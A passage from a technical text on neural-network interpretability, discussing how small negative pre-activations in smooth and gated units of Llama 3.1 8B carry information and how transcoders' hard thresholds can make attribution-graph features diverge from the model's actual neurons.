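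Small negative values can also carry specific information, and not only about grammar. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports results on eight other tests for Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing negative pre-activations in the 1% of neurons with the most unusual distributions, which harms grammar, raised the average error on these tests by about 4 percentage points. Zeroing them in the 40% with the least unusual distributions raised it by about 11 points. Treating these neurons as ReLU units therefore also loses information, even if each neuron contributes little.

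The ReLU is still a reasonable guide to one part of the problem, because a strongly negative pre-activation still gives an output close to zero, which doesn't show how much excitation the unit received. But an "inactive" smooth unit can have a slightly negative output, and in a gated unit the sign of a weight no longer determines whether a contribution excites or inhibits the unit.

Transcoders add a hard cutoff even when the original model has none. The features in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders output exactly zero below a threshold, so a silent feature in an attribution graph may not correspond to a silent neuron in the model. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are single gated neurons split by the sign of their activation. A feature may therefore go silent because its neuron's activation has changed sign, while another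 feature for the same neuron becomes active.
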